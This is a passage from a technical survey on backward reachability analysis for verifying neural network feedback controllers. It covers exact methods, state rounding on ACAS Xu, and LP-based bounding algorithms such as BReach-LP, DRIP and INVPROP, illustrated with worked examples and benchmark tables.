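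Zhang and Xu generally prefer the forward direction for proving safety, because a forward computation can use the small initial set as its domain. A backward one usually needs the whole operating region, over which more neurons can switch. They use the backward set mainly after a proof has failed, to find the starting states that lead to the unsafe region. In their example, they compute the set for t = 5 and list the unsafe sequences. They report no run times, and their networks, with 12 units in total, are far smaller than most controllers.

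### Rounding the state

Another way to compute the set exactly is to change the controller. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, divide the states into cells and round each state to a representative of its cell before passing it to the network. Running the network once per cell then gives the command for every state in that cell, whatever the network's size, architecture or activation functions.

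In the running example, suppose each cell is one unit wide and includes its right end, and the network receives the cell's midpoint. A vehicle at 1.9 then receives the control −1.5 instead of −1.9 and moves to 1.35, just outside the obstacle, whereas the real controller moves it to 0.95, inside the obstacle. A vehicle at 2.2 moves to 0.8, inside the obstacle, instead of 1.1, outside it. The exact backprojection set is [−2/3, 5/3] ∪ (2, 7/3] for the rounded system and [−2/3, 2] for the real one. Neither set contains the other, so a safety proof for the rounded system doesn't establish whether the original is safe. Cells a tenth as wide make both errors ten times smaller but don't remove them.

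Bak and Tran applied this to the complete ACAS Xu closed loop. The prototype compresses a large table of rules into 45 networks and issues one of five advisories every second: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The analysis starts from the collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and divides them into cells by position, speed and heading.

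For a fixed turn rate the aircraft's motion is linear and reversible, so multiplying by a matrix gives the exact set of states one second earlier. The algorithm lists the cells that this set touches and runs the networks on each. It keeps only the cells in which the network would have issued the advisory just reversed, then repeats the process from those cells. A branch ends when no predecessors remain. If a predecessor lies more than 60,760 feet away, beyond the system's operating range, the algorithm has found a complete path from a valid start to a collision.

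The first run covered the full range of speeds with about 1.27 million starting cells. It found collisions within a minute, and the aircraft still collided when Bak and Tran replayed these cases with the original networks and no rounding. In one case, an aircraft was already moving clear when the system turned it back into the other's path. The prototype can therefore fail even when sensors are perfect, every advisory is obeyed immediately and the intruder flies straight.

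Random simulation had trouble finding the same cases. When the aircraft were changing height relative to each other, it produced an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million simulations. In 150 million such simulations, the fastest ownship (the aircraft the system controls) involved in a collision flew at 343 feet per second. The backward search found a collision with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second.

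Safety proofs were harder to get. With the ownship's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the algorithm proved the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The proof does not cover the original networks, so an operator would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft to use it. Bak and Tran suggest this could help with certification because the controller would then behave like a large lookup table. They expect rounding to degrade performance slightly in most cases, but did not measure the effect here.

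They also proved that refining the cells eventually yields either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a real collision in the original. The theorem is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out, because the process may stop at a safe rounded system while the original is still unsafe. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler collision-avoidance system took 227 processor-hours at fixed speeds. Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe at the same speeds in 60.6 seconds, or at most about two processor-hours on their machine.

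### How far exactness reaches

Region-by-region search slows down mainly as the number of state variables grows, and all of Vincent and Schwager's closed-loop sets have only two. The quadrotor network of Rober and colleagues has 40 neurons and six inputs, so the Nⁿ estimate is about 4 billion regions. At the speed of the ten-step oscillator computation, roughly 35 regions a second, one step would take more than three years on the same laptop, or about seven months if the estimate is again six times too high. More processors or a smaller search area would shorten this. The ACAS Xu tests, with five inputs and 300 neurons, finished in half a minute because the property concerned only part of the input space. In a control loop, the backreachable set can also restrict the search if the target is small and the control limits are tight.

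Hybrid zonotopes depend much less on the number of state variables, but the number of binary variables grows with the number of neurons times the number of steps. The quadrotor network would need 200 binary variables for five steps, not counting any needed for limits on its controls. A 300-neuron network would need 1,500 for the same horizon unless many of its neurons could not switch between active and inactive. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues used at most 95. Both had the same network size and horizon, so they do not show how solving time grows with either.

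Long horizons are possible when each step is simple. The pendulum computation covered 50 steps because each step had only 12 neurons, and the taxiing computation covered 51 because merging kept the list of polytopes short. Rounding removes the limit on network size, but each additional controller input multiplies the number of cells.

An exact formula can still give an inexact result because computers round their arithmetic. Bak and Tran point out that this rounding can make network verification tools unsound. Their own method avoids the problem inside the network because it only runs the network, but it still solves LPs in floating-point arithmetic to decide which cells a set touches.

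## How do linear programs bound the set when the plant is linear?

Linear programming methods over-approximate the backprojection set by replacing the many linear pieces of a ReLU network with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. Akinwande and colleagues point out that most backward methods for neural controllers assume a linear plant. Under that assumption, the whole computation reduces to linear programs.

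The basic method is BReach-LP, which Rober and colleagues introduced in 2022. It builds on the backward analysis of Everett and colleagues, who bounded a network over the backreachable set to compute under-approximations. Their closed-form formula finds states from which every control within the bounds leads to the target. BReach-LP uses LPs for the last stage instead, because a safety proof needs all the states from which at least one control within the bounds leads to the target, and the formula cannot provide them.

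### A box around the backreachable set

Write the plant as x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c, as before. BReach-LP first ignores the network and collects every pair of a state x and a control u that satisfies

Ax + Bu + c ∈ target, u ∈ U, x ∈ X.

If the target, U and X are polytopes, all of these constraints are linear. Solving two LPs for each state variable then gives a box B̄₁ around the backreachable set, where the bar marks a computed over-approximation. The quadrotor has six state variables, so it needs twelve LPs.

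In the running example, B̄₁ is the interval [−2/3, 6] found earlier. With several state variables, the box usually contains states outside the backreachable set. The proof remains valid, because bounds that hold over the whole box also hold over any part of it.

### Two lines around one neuron

The next stage bounds the network over B̄₁. Consider one ReLU neuron with input y and output z = max(0, y), and suppose that y lies between l and r over the box. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and z = y exactly. If r ≤ 0, it is always inactive and z = 0 exactly. Only a neuron with l < 0 < r introduces an error, and three inequalities bound it:

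z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ r(y − l)/(r − l).

Together, these inequalities describe a triangle. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that this triangle is the smallest convex region containing the neuron's graph, so no other linear inequalities on y and z could be tighter.

In the running example the neuron's input is the position x, so l = −2/3 and r = 6. The slope of the upper side is 6 ÷ 20/3 = 0.9, which gives

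max(0, x) ≤ 0.9(x + 2/3) = 0.9x + 0.6.

This line meets the ReLU at both ends of the box, and the gap between them is widest at the kink, x = 0, where the neuron outputs 0 but the line allows any output up to 0.6.

BReach-LP computes its bounds with CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues developed for checking classifiers (*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, 2018). CROWN keeps the upper side of the triangle but uses a single lower line, z ≥ ay, with a slope a between 0 and 1. It sets a = 1 if r ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. Over [−2/3, 6], a = 1 leaves an area of 2/9, while a = 0 would leave 18. Giving the lower line the upper line's slope, 0.9, would leave an area of 2. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls this use of equal slopes the parallel relaxation.

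The controller is u = −max(0, x), and the minus sign swaps the two lines. The upper line on the neuron gives the lower bound on the control, and the lower line gives the upper bound:

−0.9x − 0.6 ≤ π(x) ≤ −x.

### From one neuron to a whole network

For a network with many neurons, CROWN produces bounds of the same form,

Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α,

where Φ and Ψ are matrices and α and β are vectors. It starts at the output and substitutes its way back to the input. Suppose an output equals 2z₁ − 3z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are outputs of the last hidden layer. To bound it from above, CROWN replaces z₁ with its upper line, because its weight is positive, and z₂ with its lower line, because its weight is negative. The result is a linear function of the two neurons' inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN repeats the substitution for that layer and continues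 until only x remains. This pass runs backward through the layers of the network and not through time.

Each line depends on the range [l, r] of its neuron's input, so CROWN must first run the same procedure for all earlier layers. For a network with m layers of n neurons, the work grows in proportion to m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, and typical controllers are hundreds of times smaller. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid by using tangents and chords as the lines, so BReach-LP also works for networks with those activations.

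Bounding each neuron separately discards information about how neurons depend on one another. Suppose z₁ = max(0, x) and z₂ = max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1, so that z₁ − z₂ = x. At x = 0 both neurons output 0, but each triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.5, so the bounds allow a difference anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. This happens even though the triangle is the tightest convex bound for each neuron alone.

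*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) computed the best bounds obtainable by relaxing the network layer by layer in this way, and even these were loose in every case it considered. Its tests measured how well classifiers resist altered inputs, and the paper notes that some applications need tighter bounds than others. A backward analysis can also split its box into smaller cells and bound the network on each one separately, which the next section covers.

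### A box around the backprojection set

In the last stage, BReach-LP replaces the control limits with the network's bounds. The constraints are now

Ax + Bu + c ∈ target, Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α, x ∈ B̄₁.

Two more LPs for each state variable find its smallest and largest values under these constraints, which define the box P̄₁ around the backprojection set.

In the running example the constraints are

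−1 ≤ 1.5x + u ≤ 1, −0.9x − 0.6 ≤ u ≤ −x, −2/3 ≤ x ≤ 6.

The strongest leftward push the bounds allow is u = −0.9x − 0.6, which takes the vehicle to 0.6x − 0.6. This position is at most 1 when x ≤ 8/3, so the right end of the computed set is 8/3. At x = 8/3 the real network outputs −8/3 and the vehicle stops at 4/3, outside the obstacle, but the bounds also allow u = −3, which would bring it to 1.

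The left end of the computed set comes from the constraint x ≥ −2/3. Without it, the set would extend to x = −2, because for negative x the upper bound u ≤ −x allows positive inputs that the network never outputs. That bound was derived only for [−2/3, 6], and the constraint prevents the LP from using it elsewhere.

The computed set is therefore P̄₁ = [−2/3, 8/3], while the true set is [−2/3, 2]. Their lengths are 10/3 and 8/3, so the computed set is 25% longer than the true set.

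P̄₁ always contains the true set. If the network drives the system from a state x into the target with control u = π(x), then the pair (x, u) satisfies the plant constraint. Since u lies in U, x lies in the backreachable set and therefore in B̄₁. CROWN's bounds hold everywhere in B̄₁, so u lies between them. The pair therefore satisfies every LP constraint, and each component of x lies between the minimum and maximum that the LPs return. This holds however loose CROWN's bounds are, so loose bounds can enlarge P̄₁ but cannot make it exclude a dangerous state.

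### Several steps back

For the second step, BReach-LP uses P̄₁ as the target and repeats all three stages. The result still contains the true set P₂. A state in P₂ moves into P₁, which lies inside P̄₁, so the one-step argument applies again.

In the running example, the states from which some admissible control leads into [−2/3, 8/3] form the interval [−4/9, 64/9]. The upper line over this interval is about 0.941x + 0.418, so the bounds allow a next position as low as 0.559x − 0.418. Requiring this to be at most 8/3 gives x ≤ 5.52. The computed set, [−4/9, 5.52], is 34% longer than the true set, [−4/9, 4], whereas the excess was 25% after the first step. Most of the new excess comes from the first step, since the same calculation starting from the exact set [−2/3, 2] would have given a right end of 4.30.

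Vehicles that start in [5, 6] are safe for two steps, but this error extends the computed set to 5.52, so BReach-LP cannot rule out a collision.

BReach-LP is a concrete method, meaning that it replaces the set with a box after every step and keeps only the box. With more than one state variable, the boxes add an error even if the bounds on the network are perfect. Suppose a plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, and the target is an upright square centred there. One step back, the true set is the same square rotated by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. A concrete method uses that box as the next target, so the area doubles again at the next step. After eight steps the true set is the original square again, but the concrete box is 256 times as large. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect.

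A symbolic method avoids most of this growth by keeping the constraints of several steps in one problem. Number the states by the steps that remain, so that xₜ is t steps from the target and x₀ is in it. The LP then contains, for every s from t down to 1,

xₛ₋₁ = Axₛ + Buₛ + c, Φₛxₛ + βₛ ≤ uₛ ≤ Ψₛxₛ + αₛ, xₛ₋₁ ∈ P̄ₛ₋₁,

where P̄₀ is the target itself. It minimises and maximises each component of xₜ, and the result is a box only at that step. For the rotating plant, the LP keeps all eight turns as equations and returns the original square. The argument for soundness carries over, because the real path from any state in Pₜ, with the network's real controls, satisfies every constraint.

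The drawback is that the LP for step t has t times as many variables as a one-step LP. For the quadrotor model, which has six state variables and three controls, six steps need 54 variables instead of 9. LPs of this size are still quick to solve. For a nonlinear plant, however, the problems become MILPs and every extra step adds integer variables, so a fully symbolic method needs much more computation.

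### ReBReach-LP and HyBReach-LP

Rober and colleagues used the symbolic constraints in ReBReach-LP, which comes from the same 2022 paper as BReach-LP. ReBReach-LP first runs BReach-LP over the whole horizon. It then returns to each set from the second step onward, bounds the network again over P̄ₜ instead of the larger B̄ₜ, and solves the symbolic LPs.

HyBReach-LP, which Rober and colleagues added in their longer follow-up paper, makes a single pass. Like BReach-LP, it bounds the network over B̄ₜ, but it solves the symbolic LPs immediately. It then bounds the network again over the resulting box P̄ₜ and keeps the new bounds for the LPs of earlier times. Each backreachable box is also computed from a set that the symbolic constraints have already tightened.

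In the running example, the difference appears at the second step, where the new upper line over P̄₁ = [−2/3, 8/3] is 0.8x + 0.53. If y is the position after the first move, the second move can bring the vehicle no lower than 0.7y − 0.53. This must be at most 1, so y can be at most 2.19, whereas BReach-LP allowed values up to 2.67. HyBReach-LP combines this limit with the bounds over [−4/9, 7.11], and ReBReach-LP combines it with tighter bounds over [−4/9, 5.52].

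| Method | Second set | Excess length |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | [−4/9, 4] | none |
| ReBReach-LP | [−4/9, 4.53] | 12% |
| HyBReach-LP | [−4/9, 4.67] | 15% |
| BReach-LP | [−4/9, 5.52] | 34% |

Both symbolic methods prove that vehicles starting in [5, 6] are safe for two steps. The example has one state variable, so an interval has the same shape as the true set and there is no wrapping effect to remove. All of the improvement therefore comes from better bounds on the network.

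ReBReach-LP gets its tighter sets by solving a second round of LPs. With n state variables, N cells and T steps, BReach-LP solves 2nNT LPs to compute its backprojection sets, while ReBReach-LP solves 2nN(2T − 1). For two state variables, one cell and five steps, BReach-LP solves 20 LPs and ReBReach-LP solves 36. HyBReach-LP solves as many LPs as BReach-LP, but its LPs are larger.

### Measurements on the double integrator

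Rober and colleagues compared the three algorithms on a double integrator with position p and velocity v:

p⁺ = p + v + 0.5u, v⁺ = v + u,

with steps of one second. The controller is the one that Everett and colleagues had used, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons each. It imitates a model predictive controller, which chooses each control by optimising over a short prediction of the future. Rober and colleagues measured the error of the last set by

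error = (area of the computed box − area of the tightest box) ÷ area of the tightest box.

The tightest box is the smallest one that contains the true backprojection set, and it was estimated by simulating many starting states. An error of 0 means that the method found this box. The error leaves out the gap between the box and the true set, so the computed sets are looser than the figures suggest. Sampling has a small opposite effect because it can miss the extreme points of the true set but cannot add false ones, which tends to make the estimated box too small and the error too large.

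| Algorithm | Final error | Run time, original code | Run time, improved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 1.54 s | 0.86 s |
| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 2.24 s | 0.84 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 3.41 s | 1.43 s |

An error of 24.5 means that BReach-LP's last box has 25.5 times the area of the tightest one. If both sides were too long by the same factor, each would be about five times the length it should be. HyBReach-LP's box has 5.7 times the area of the tightest one, and ReBReach-LP's has about 4 times. The 2022 conference paper reported similar errors for the same plant and controller, 21.96 for BReach-LP and 2.74 for ReBReach-LP.

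The improved code sets up the LPs so that the solver library can handle many similar problems efficiently, and it skips any LP that cannot enlarge the box found so far. With these changes, HyBReach-LP becomes the best choice. It takes no longer than BReach-LP and has about a fifth of its error, and Rober and colleagues recommend it as the default. ReBReach-LP remains the most accurate but takes about 70% longer. All three finish within seconds, though the network has only ten hidden neurons and the plant has two state variables.

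Even the best result here is about four times too large in area. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) attributes this mainly to the use of boxes and to the size of the backreachable set, over which the first bounds on the network have to hold.

### Why fine partitioning leaves an error

Dividing the backreachable box into smaller cells tightens the bounds on the network, because each pair of lines then covers a smaller region. Rober and colleagues divided the box into 100 × 100 cells for the double integrator, but HyBReach-LP's error did not fall to zero.

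The cells improve the bounds only at the step the algorithm is computing. For every later step, the LP uses a single pair of bounds over the whole box P̄ₛ. The corners of that box often lie outside the true set Pₛ. From such a corner, the network's real control misses the target, but the bounds may also allow a control that reaches it. The LP can then accept a path that goes through the boxes but not through the true sets. Rober and colleagues show two such points in the box for the fifth step.

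The tightest box around a backprojection set can contain states that never reach the target. For example, suppose the state is (a, b), with both values between 0 and 1. The network computes |a − b| as max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a), and the plant replaces a with the result and leaves b unchanged. The target contains all states with a ≤ 0.1. The true one-step set is the diagonal strip where |a − b| ≤ 0.1, and the tightest box around it is the whole square. This box includes the corner (1, 0), where the network outputs 1, so the state stays there and never reaches the target.

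Over the whole square, both neurons have inputs between −1 and 1, so CROWN uses the lower lines a − b and b − a. These sum to 0, so the bounds allow an output of 0 at every state, including (1, 0). In the LP for the second step, (1, 0) moves to itself, which is inside the box, and the bounds for the next move then allow it to enter the target. Even using the exact network for the first move, which very fine cells approximate, does not help, because the error is in the second. The line a − b is also a valid lower bound on the network's output and would exclude this corner, where it equals 1, but CROWN's rule for choosing slopes does not pick it.

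Boxes therefore add states that don't belong to the set, and the bounds on the network must hold at those states as well. Rober and colleagues suggest replacing boxes with shapes that fit the true sets more closely.

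## How can the relaxation of the network be made tighter?

Closer-fitting shapes remove only part of the error. Much of the rest comes from the relaxation domain, the region of states where the linear bounds on the network must hold. BReach-LP derives this region from the control limits alone, without using the network. In the running example the domain is [−2/3, 6]. The upper line gets its slope of 0.9 from the state x = 6, which moves to 3 under the network's control, clear of the obstacle. If the controls could go down to −10 instead of −8, the domain would end at 7.33 and the computed set would end at 2.76 instead of 2.67, although the network and the true set would not change.

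Tighter bounds need either a smaller domain or more information about what the network does inside it.

### Splitting the domain

An analyst can split the domain into cells, then bound the network and solve the LPs on each cell. A box around all the results still contains the true set, because every state in the domain lies in some cell.

Suppose the analyst cuts [−2/3, 6] at its midpoint, 8/3. On the right-hand cell the neuron is always active, so its relaxation is exact. No state there reaches the obstacle, so the LP has no solution and the analyst can discard the cell. On the left-hand cell the upper line has a slope of 0.8, and the right end of the computed set falls to 2.19. A cut anywhere between 0 and 2 would give the exact answer, because the neuron is always active to the right of the cut. The LP there returns the true end, 2, and the set computed on the left-hand cell cannot extend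 past the cut.

The placement of cuts therefore matters more than their number, so Rober and colleagues built a guided partitioning method in their follow-up paper. The algorithm draws random states from the domain, simulates the real closed loop from each, and puts a box Q around the sampled states that reach the target. Any box that contains the true set must also contain Q, so cutting inside Q cannot improve the estimate. The algorithm then takes the cell that extends farthest from Q and cuts it in two. If the cell contains samples that reach the target, the cut leaves all of them on one side. Otherwise, it halves the cell. A new cell in which no state satisfies the relaxed constraints needs no further cuts. The process ends when the number of cells reaches a set limit or no cell is worth cutting.

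In the running example, the successful samples fill most of [−2/3, 2], so a first cut at the right edge of Q falls just below 2 and gives the exact set. The proof remains valid with random samples because they only decide where the cuts go, and the cells still cover the whole domain.

On the double integrator, guided partitioning took about two seconds to reach the lowest error the method allows. A uniform 12 × 12 grid had not reached it after five seconds. The difference is much larger on the six-variable quadrotor model, where a uniform grid needed five cells per variable, or 15,625 in total, to prove the flight safe. The guided run had a budget of 750 cells.

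| Version of HyBReach-LP on the quadrotor | Run time |
|---|---|
| Uniform cells, original code | 3,796 s |
| Uniform cells, faster set-up of similar LPs | 2,064 s |
| Uniform cells, faster set-up, irrelevant LPs skipped | 1,365 s |
| Guided cells, faster set-up, irrelevant LPs skipped | 28 s |

A linear program (LP) is irrelevant if the cell's limit for a variable is already inside the box found so far. The two improvements to LP handling cut the time by a factor of 2.8, and guided partitioning cut it by a further factor of 49.

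### Splitting the target as well

Using finer cells does not remove all of the error, because at the steps nearer the target one pair of bounds still has to hold over a whole box. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) tested whether replacing the axis-aligned boxes with rectangles rotated to fit the sets would remove the remaining error, but the error still stopped falling after a certain number of cells.

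The HyBReach-LP+ algorithm therefore splits the target too. It runs the whole backward computation for each piece and takes the union of the results. A smaller piece has a smaller backprojection set, so the boxes shrink at every step, which tightens the bounds that the LPs for earlier times reuse.

In the running example, the obstacle [−1, 1] splits into [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. Every state that can reach [0, 1] is at or above zero, where the neuron is always active, so the backprojection estimate for that piece, [0, 2], is exact. The estimate for the other piece is [−2/3, 0.97], and the union of the two is the exact set [−2/3, 2]. A second step back gives [0, 4] and [−4/9, 2.43], whose union is again exact. With this split, even the basic BReach-LP, which failed on the whole obstacle, can prove that vehicles starting in [5, 6] are safe for two steps. The example suits this method well because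 the cut at 0 maps back to the state where the neuron switches on.

Splitting the target does little by itself when the control limits are wide. Even if the target were the single point 0, the control limits would give the domain [0, 16/3], only a fifth shorter than the domain for the whole obstacle.

Experiments by Rober and colleagues on the double integrator support this. They went five steps back from five randomly placed targets and averaged the error at the last step. Splitting only the target gave the worst results for a given computing time. Splitting only the backreachable set did better until the error stopped falling, and 144 cells were no better than fewer. The hybrid method, which splits both, brought the error close to zero with 16 pieces of the target and 9 cells for each, also 144 cells in total. Both 144-cell arrangements need at most 2,880 LPs. At equal computing time, the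 hybrid method had nearly ten times less error than either kind of splitting alone.

The paper does not test a larger system. Splitting the quadrotor's target set in half along each of its six variables would give 64 pieces, each needing its own backward computation.

### Using each result as the next domain

A computed set is also a valid domain for relaxing the network, and it is usually smaller than the box it came from. DRIP, which Everett and colleagues proposed in 2022, bounds the closed loop over an initial domain, computes a set, and repeats both steps with each new set as the domain. ReBReach-LP also bounds the network again over its sets, but only once.

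In the running example the left end stays at −2/3, and the right end moves as follows.

| Pass | Domain | Slope of the upper line | New right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2/3, 6] | 0.900 | 2.667 |
| 2 | [−2/3, 2.667] | 0.800 | 2.190 |
| 3 | [−2/3, 2.190] | 0.767 | 2.061 |
| 4 | [−2/3, 2.061] | 0.756 | 2.020 |

The right end tends to 2, the true value, and the excess shrinks by a factor of about three in each later pass.

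Every pass of the method produces a valid over-approximation of the true backprojection set, so the analyst can stop after any pass. The first domain, the box around the backreachable set, contains the true set. The bounds hold everywhere in the domain, so every state of the true set passes the test that they define. The new set consists of the states in the domain that pass this test, so it also contains the true set, and the same argument applies when it becomes the next domain.

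DRIP also replaces the boxes with polytopes. Let the target be the set of states y with Hy ≤ h, as before. DRIP applies CROWN to the whole closed loop instead of the network alone, and asks for lower bounds on exactly the quantities that the target limits:

Mx + n ≤ Hx⁺ for every x in the domain.

A state x can reach the target only if Mx + n ≤ h. These inequalities and those of the domain define the new polytope, so the algorithm does not solve LPs to find its faces. The analyst does not have to choose the face directions either, because the target and the loop determine them.

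The next pass then needs bounds over a polytope. CROWN must minimize a linear function over the domain, which is easy for a box because each variable can be set separately. DRIP writes each state as a weighted average of the polytope's corners, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A linear function of these weights reaches its minimum when all the weight is on one corner, so the minimum is the smallest of the function's values at the corners. DRIP implements this by adding a linear layer before the loop to convert the weights into states.

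Everett and colleagues tested the parts separately on the double integrator. With boxes and LPs, repeated passes helped, but only up to five. Polytopes made the first three sets nearly perfect after five passes, and bounding the loop directly over the polytopes tightened the last two. The full method, DRIP, reduced BReach-LP's error at the final step by a factor of 371 in a similar time, about 0.3 seconds, without any splitting. Its advantage over the best earlier method, ReBReach-LP, would be smaller, because ReBReach-LP had already cut BReach-LP's error about eightfold by its own measure. DRIP's measure compares the computed area with the true set, whereas ReBReach-LP's uses the tightest box around that set.

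The second test used a ground robot with two state variables and a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons. After 15 passes with the obstacle split into four pieces, the first computed set lay entirely inside the obstacle. By the early-stopping argument from the first section, the robot can never collide with the obstacle if it starts outside it. The earlier methods needed four times as many pieces.

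The polytopes can become very complicated because each pass adds as many faces as the target has, and the result of each step becomes the target for the next. With five passes per step, a box with four faces can grow to 24 faces after one step back, 124 after two and 15,624 after five. Many of these faces may be redundant. Everett and colleagues saw no need to simplify the polytopes on their examples, but they note that an analyst could enclose each one in a simpler polytope. The number of corners can grow even faster with the number of state variables, so they also offer a variant that bounds the loop over a box around the polytope and never lists the corners.

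### Where refinement stalls

The running example converges to the exact set for reasons that seldom hold elsewhere. The upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the domain. Once further passes stop shrinking the set, its right end is also the right end of the domain, so the line equals the neuron's true output there and the real network sends that state to the edge of the obstacle. The left end was correct from the start because the network applies u = 0 there, the control that most helps the state reach the obstacle.

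The second piece of luck disappears if the control limits are [−8, 8] instead of [−8, 0], with the same network. The backreachable set is then [−6, 6]. CROWN uses the lower line z ≥ x for the neuron, which allows controls up to −x, and so positive controls for negative states. Successive passes give [−2, 4], [−2, 2.8] and [−2, 2.36], converging to [−2, 2]. The true set is still [−2/3, 2], so the limit is 50% too long, and further passes cannot improve it. At x = −2 the bounds allow u = 2, which would take the vehicle to −1, although the real network outputs u = 0 there.

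Refinement also cannot separate a set into pieces. The doubled controller u = −2 max(0, x) had predecessors in two intervals, [−2/3, −1/3] and [1, 2]. A convex domain has to cover the gap between them, so refinement cannot tighten the bound beyond [−2/3, 2]. Splitting can remove that gap, which is one reason to combine the two techniques, as the ground robot test did. Everett and colleagues leave the question of when the refinement passes converge to future work.

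For nonlinear plants, Akinwande and colleagues extended domain refinement in 2026.

### Using the target inside the network

CROWN computes the range of each neuron's input from the domain alone. The range for a neuron deep in the network therefore stays wide even if most of it comes from states that miss the target. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVPROP, an algorithm that removes those states from the calculation.

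Combining the constraints before and after a neuron can give much tighter bounds than using them separately. For example, a small network computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, x + 1), with x between −2 and 2 and a target of 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.02. The constraints before the first neuron only limit x to [−2, 2], and those after it only give x ≤ 1.02. But if x were negative, y would be less than 1, so x must be at least 0. Then y = 2x + 1, which forces x ≤ 0.01. The true range is therefore [0, 0.01], about 300 times narrower than the overlap of the two separate ranges.

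Reaching this range with the triangle relaxation takes several rounds. The first narrows [−2, 2] to [−1.2, 0.01]. The new range gives smaller triangles for both neurons, so the second round gives [−0.014, 0.01], and the third gives [−0.004, 0.01]. INVPROP has to repeat its passes through the layers because, with the target included, each layer's ranges depend on the layers after it as well as those before it. Ordinary bound propagation needs only one pass because each layer's ranges depend only on earlier layers.

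Solving an LP for every neuron in every round would take too long, so the algorithm uses the Lagrangian dual, a standard way to turn a constraint into a penalty. To find the right end of the set in the running example, one minimises −x over the states whose next position is at most 1. The dual drops the constraint and minimises

−x + γ × (next position − 1)

over the whole domain, for some number γ ≥ 0. For a state that satisfies the constraint, the penalty is zero or negative, so this minimum can never be higher than the true one. Every γ therefore gives a valid bound.

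Over the domain [−2/3, 6] the relaxed next position is at least 0.6x − 0.6, so the quantity to minimise is −x + γ(0.6x − 1.6). Setting γ = 0 ignores the target and gives only x ≤ 6, while γ = 1 gives x ≤ 4, γ = 5/3 gives x ≤ 8/3, and γ = 2 gives x ≤ 3.33. The tightest of these bounds is 8/3, the value the LP found. INVPROP searches for a good γ by gradient ascent, the same kind of calculation used to train networks, so it runs on graphics processors and needs no LP solver. If the search ends early, the bound is looser but still correct.

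The search also adjusts the slope of each neuron's lower line, which CROWN sets by a fixed rule. This removes the stall in the example with control limits [−8, 8]. The best slope for the left end is 0, which allows no positive control and gives −2/3 immediately. The slope for the right end is chosen separately. Kotha and colleagues describe ordinary bound propagation as the special case γ = 0.

For several time steps, the algorithm represents the plant and controller network as a single network and chains copies of it. The ten-step double integrator becomes a network of 21 layers. The constraint at the end of the chain uses the real target rather than an over-approximation from the previous step, so errors do not carry over from one set to the next as they do in DRIP. To save time, the algorithm reuses the neuron ranges it found for shorter chains.

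| System | Method | Cells | Size of computed set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, 10 steps | ReBReach-LP | several | 4,021 × true area | 42.9 s |
| Double integrator, 10 steps | INVPROP | one | 1.46 × true area | 17.9 s |
| Quadrotor, 1 step | ReBReach-LP | one | volume 64 | 11.8 s |
| Quadrotor, 1 step | ReBReach-LP | 15,625 | volume 0.064 | 662 s |
| Quadrotor, 1 step | INVPROP | one | volume 0.0000249 | 214 s |

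On the double integrator, INVPROP's set is about 2,750 times smaller than ReBReach-LP's and took less than half the time to compute. Part of the difference in size comes from shape, since INVPROP drew its set with 40 straight edges at evenly spaced angles and ReBReach-LP drew boxes. The repeated rounds also contributed. At the tenth step, they narrowed the ranges in the second hidden layer by about two orders of magnitude and reduced the set's area by about four orders of magnitude. DRIP is missing from the table because its code became numerically unstable over ten steps. Kotha and colleagues report that INVPROP also gave tighter bounds than DRIP in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

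The quadrotor volumes cover only the three position variables. According to the paper's text, the set is 257 times smaller and the run 3.29 times faster than with ReBReach-LP at 15,625 cells, but the figures in its table give about 2,570 and 3.1. The practical gain is also smaller than one would expect from either ratio, because the looser set was already tiny compared with the obstacle's volume of 8, and Rober and colleagues had already proved this flight safe with the same number of uniform cells. The comparison also omits their guided version of HyBReach-LP, which proved it safe in 28 seconds on a desktop computer.

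The work INVPROP does to refine every neuron grows with the square of the network's depth, and chaining time steps makes the network deeper. INVPROP suits boxes in higher dimensions but would be hard to use for rounder shapes, which need many more faces. An analyst can reduce the work by applying the target constraint only to the layers nearest the output. Kotha and colleagues did this on an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons and no plant. Their verifier could already prove 396 of 464 properties, and the output constraint let it prove 6 more that had previously timed out. INVPROP is now part of α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier that grew out of CROWN.

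Later work has taken up parts of these ideas. In the forward direction, *Closing the Loop* (2026) starts with boxes at each step and then tightens them by carrying linear bounds across time steps, which keeps the links between variables that boxes discard. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) gives up proof in exchange for speed. It argues that provable methods cannot scale because the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem. Its method trains an ensemble of randomised decision trees to propose regions of inputs with the desired output, then draws more samples to refine them. It gives statistical guarantees on how much of each region has that output and how much of the preimage the regions cover. These guarantees may be enough for a goal set, but obstacles are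 harder because the vehicle could crash from a state that the regions fail to cover.

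## What changes when the plant is nonlinear?

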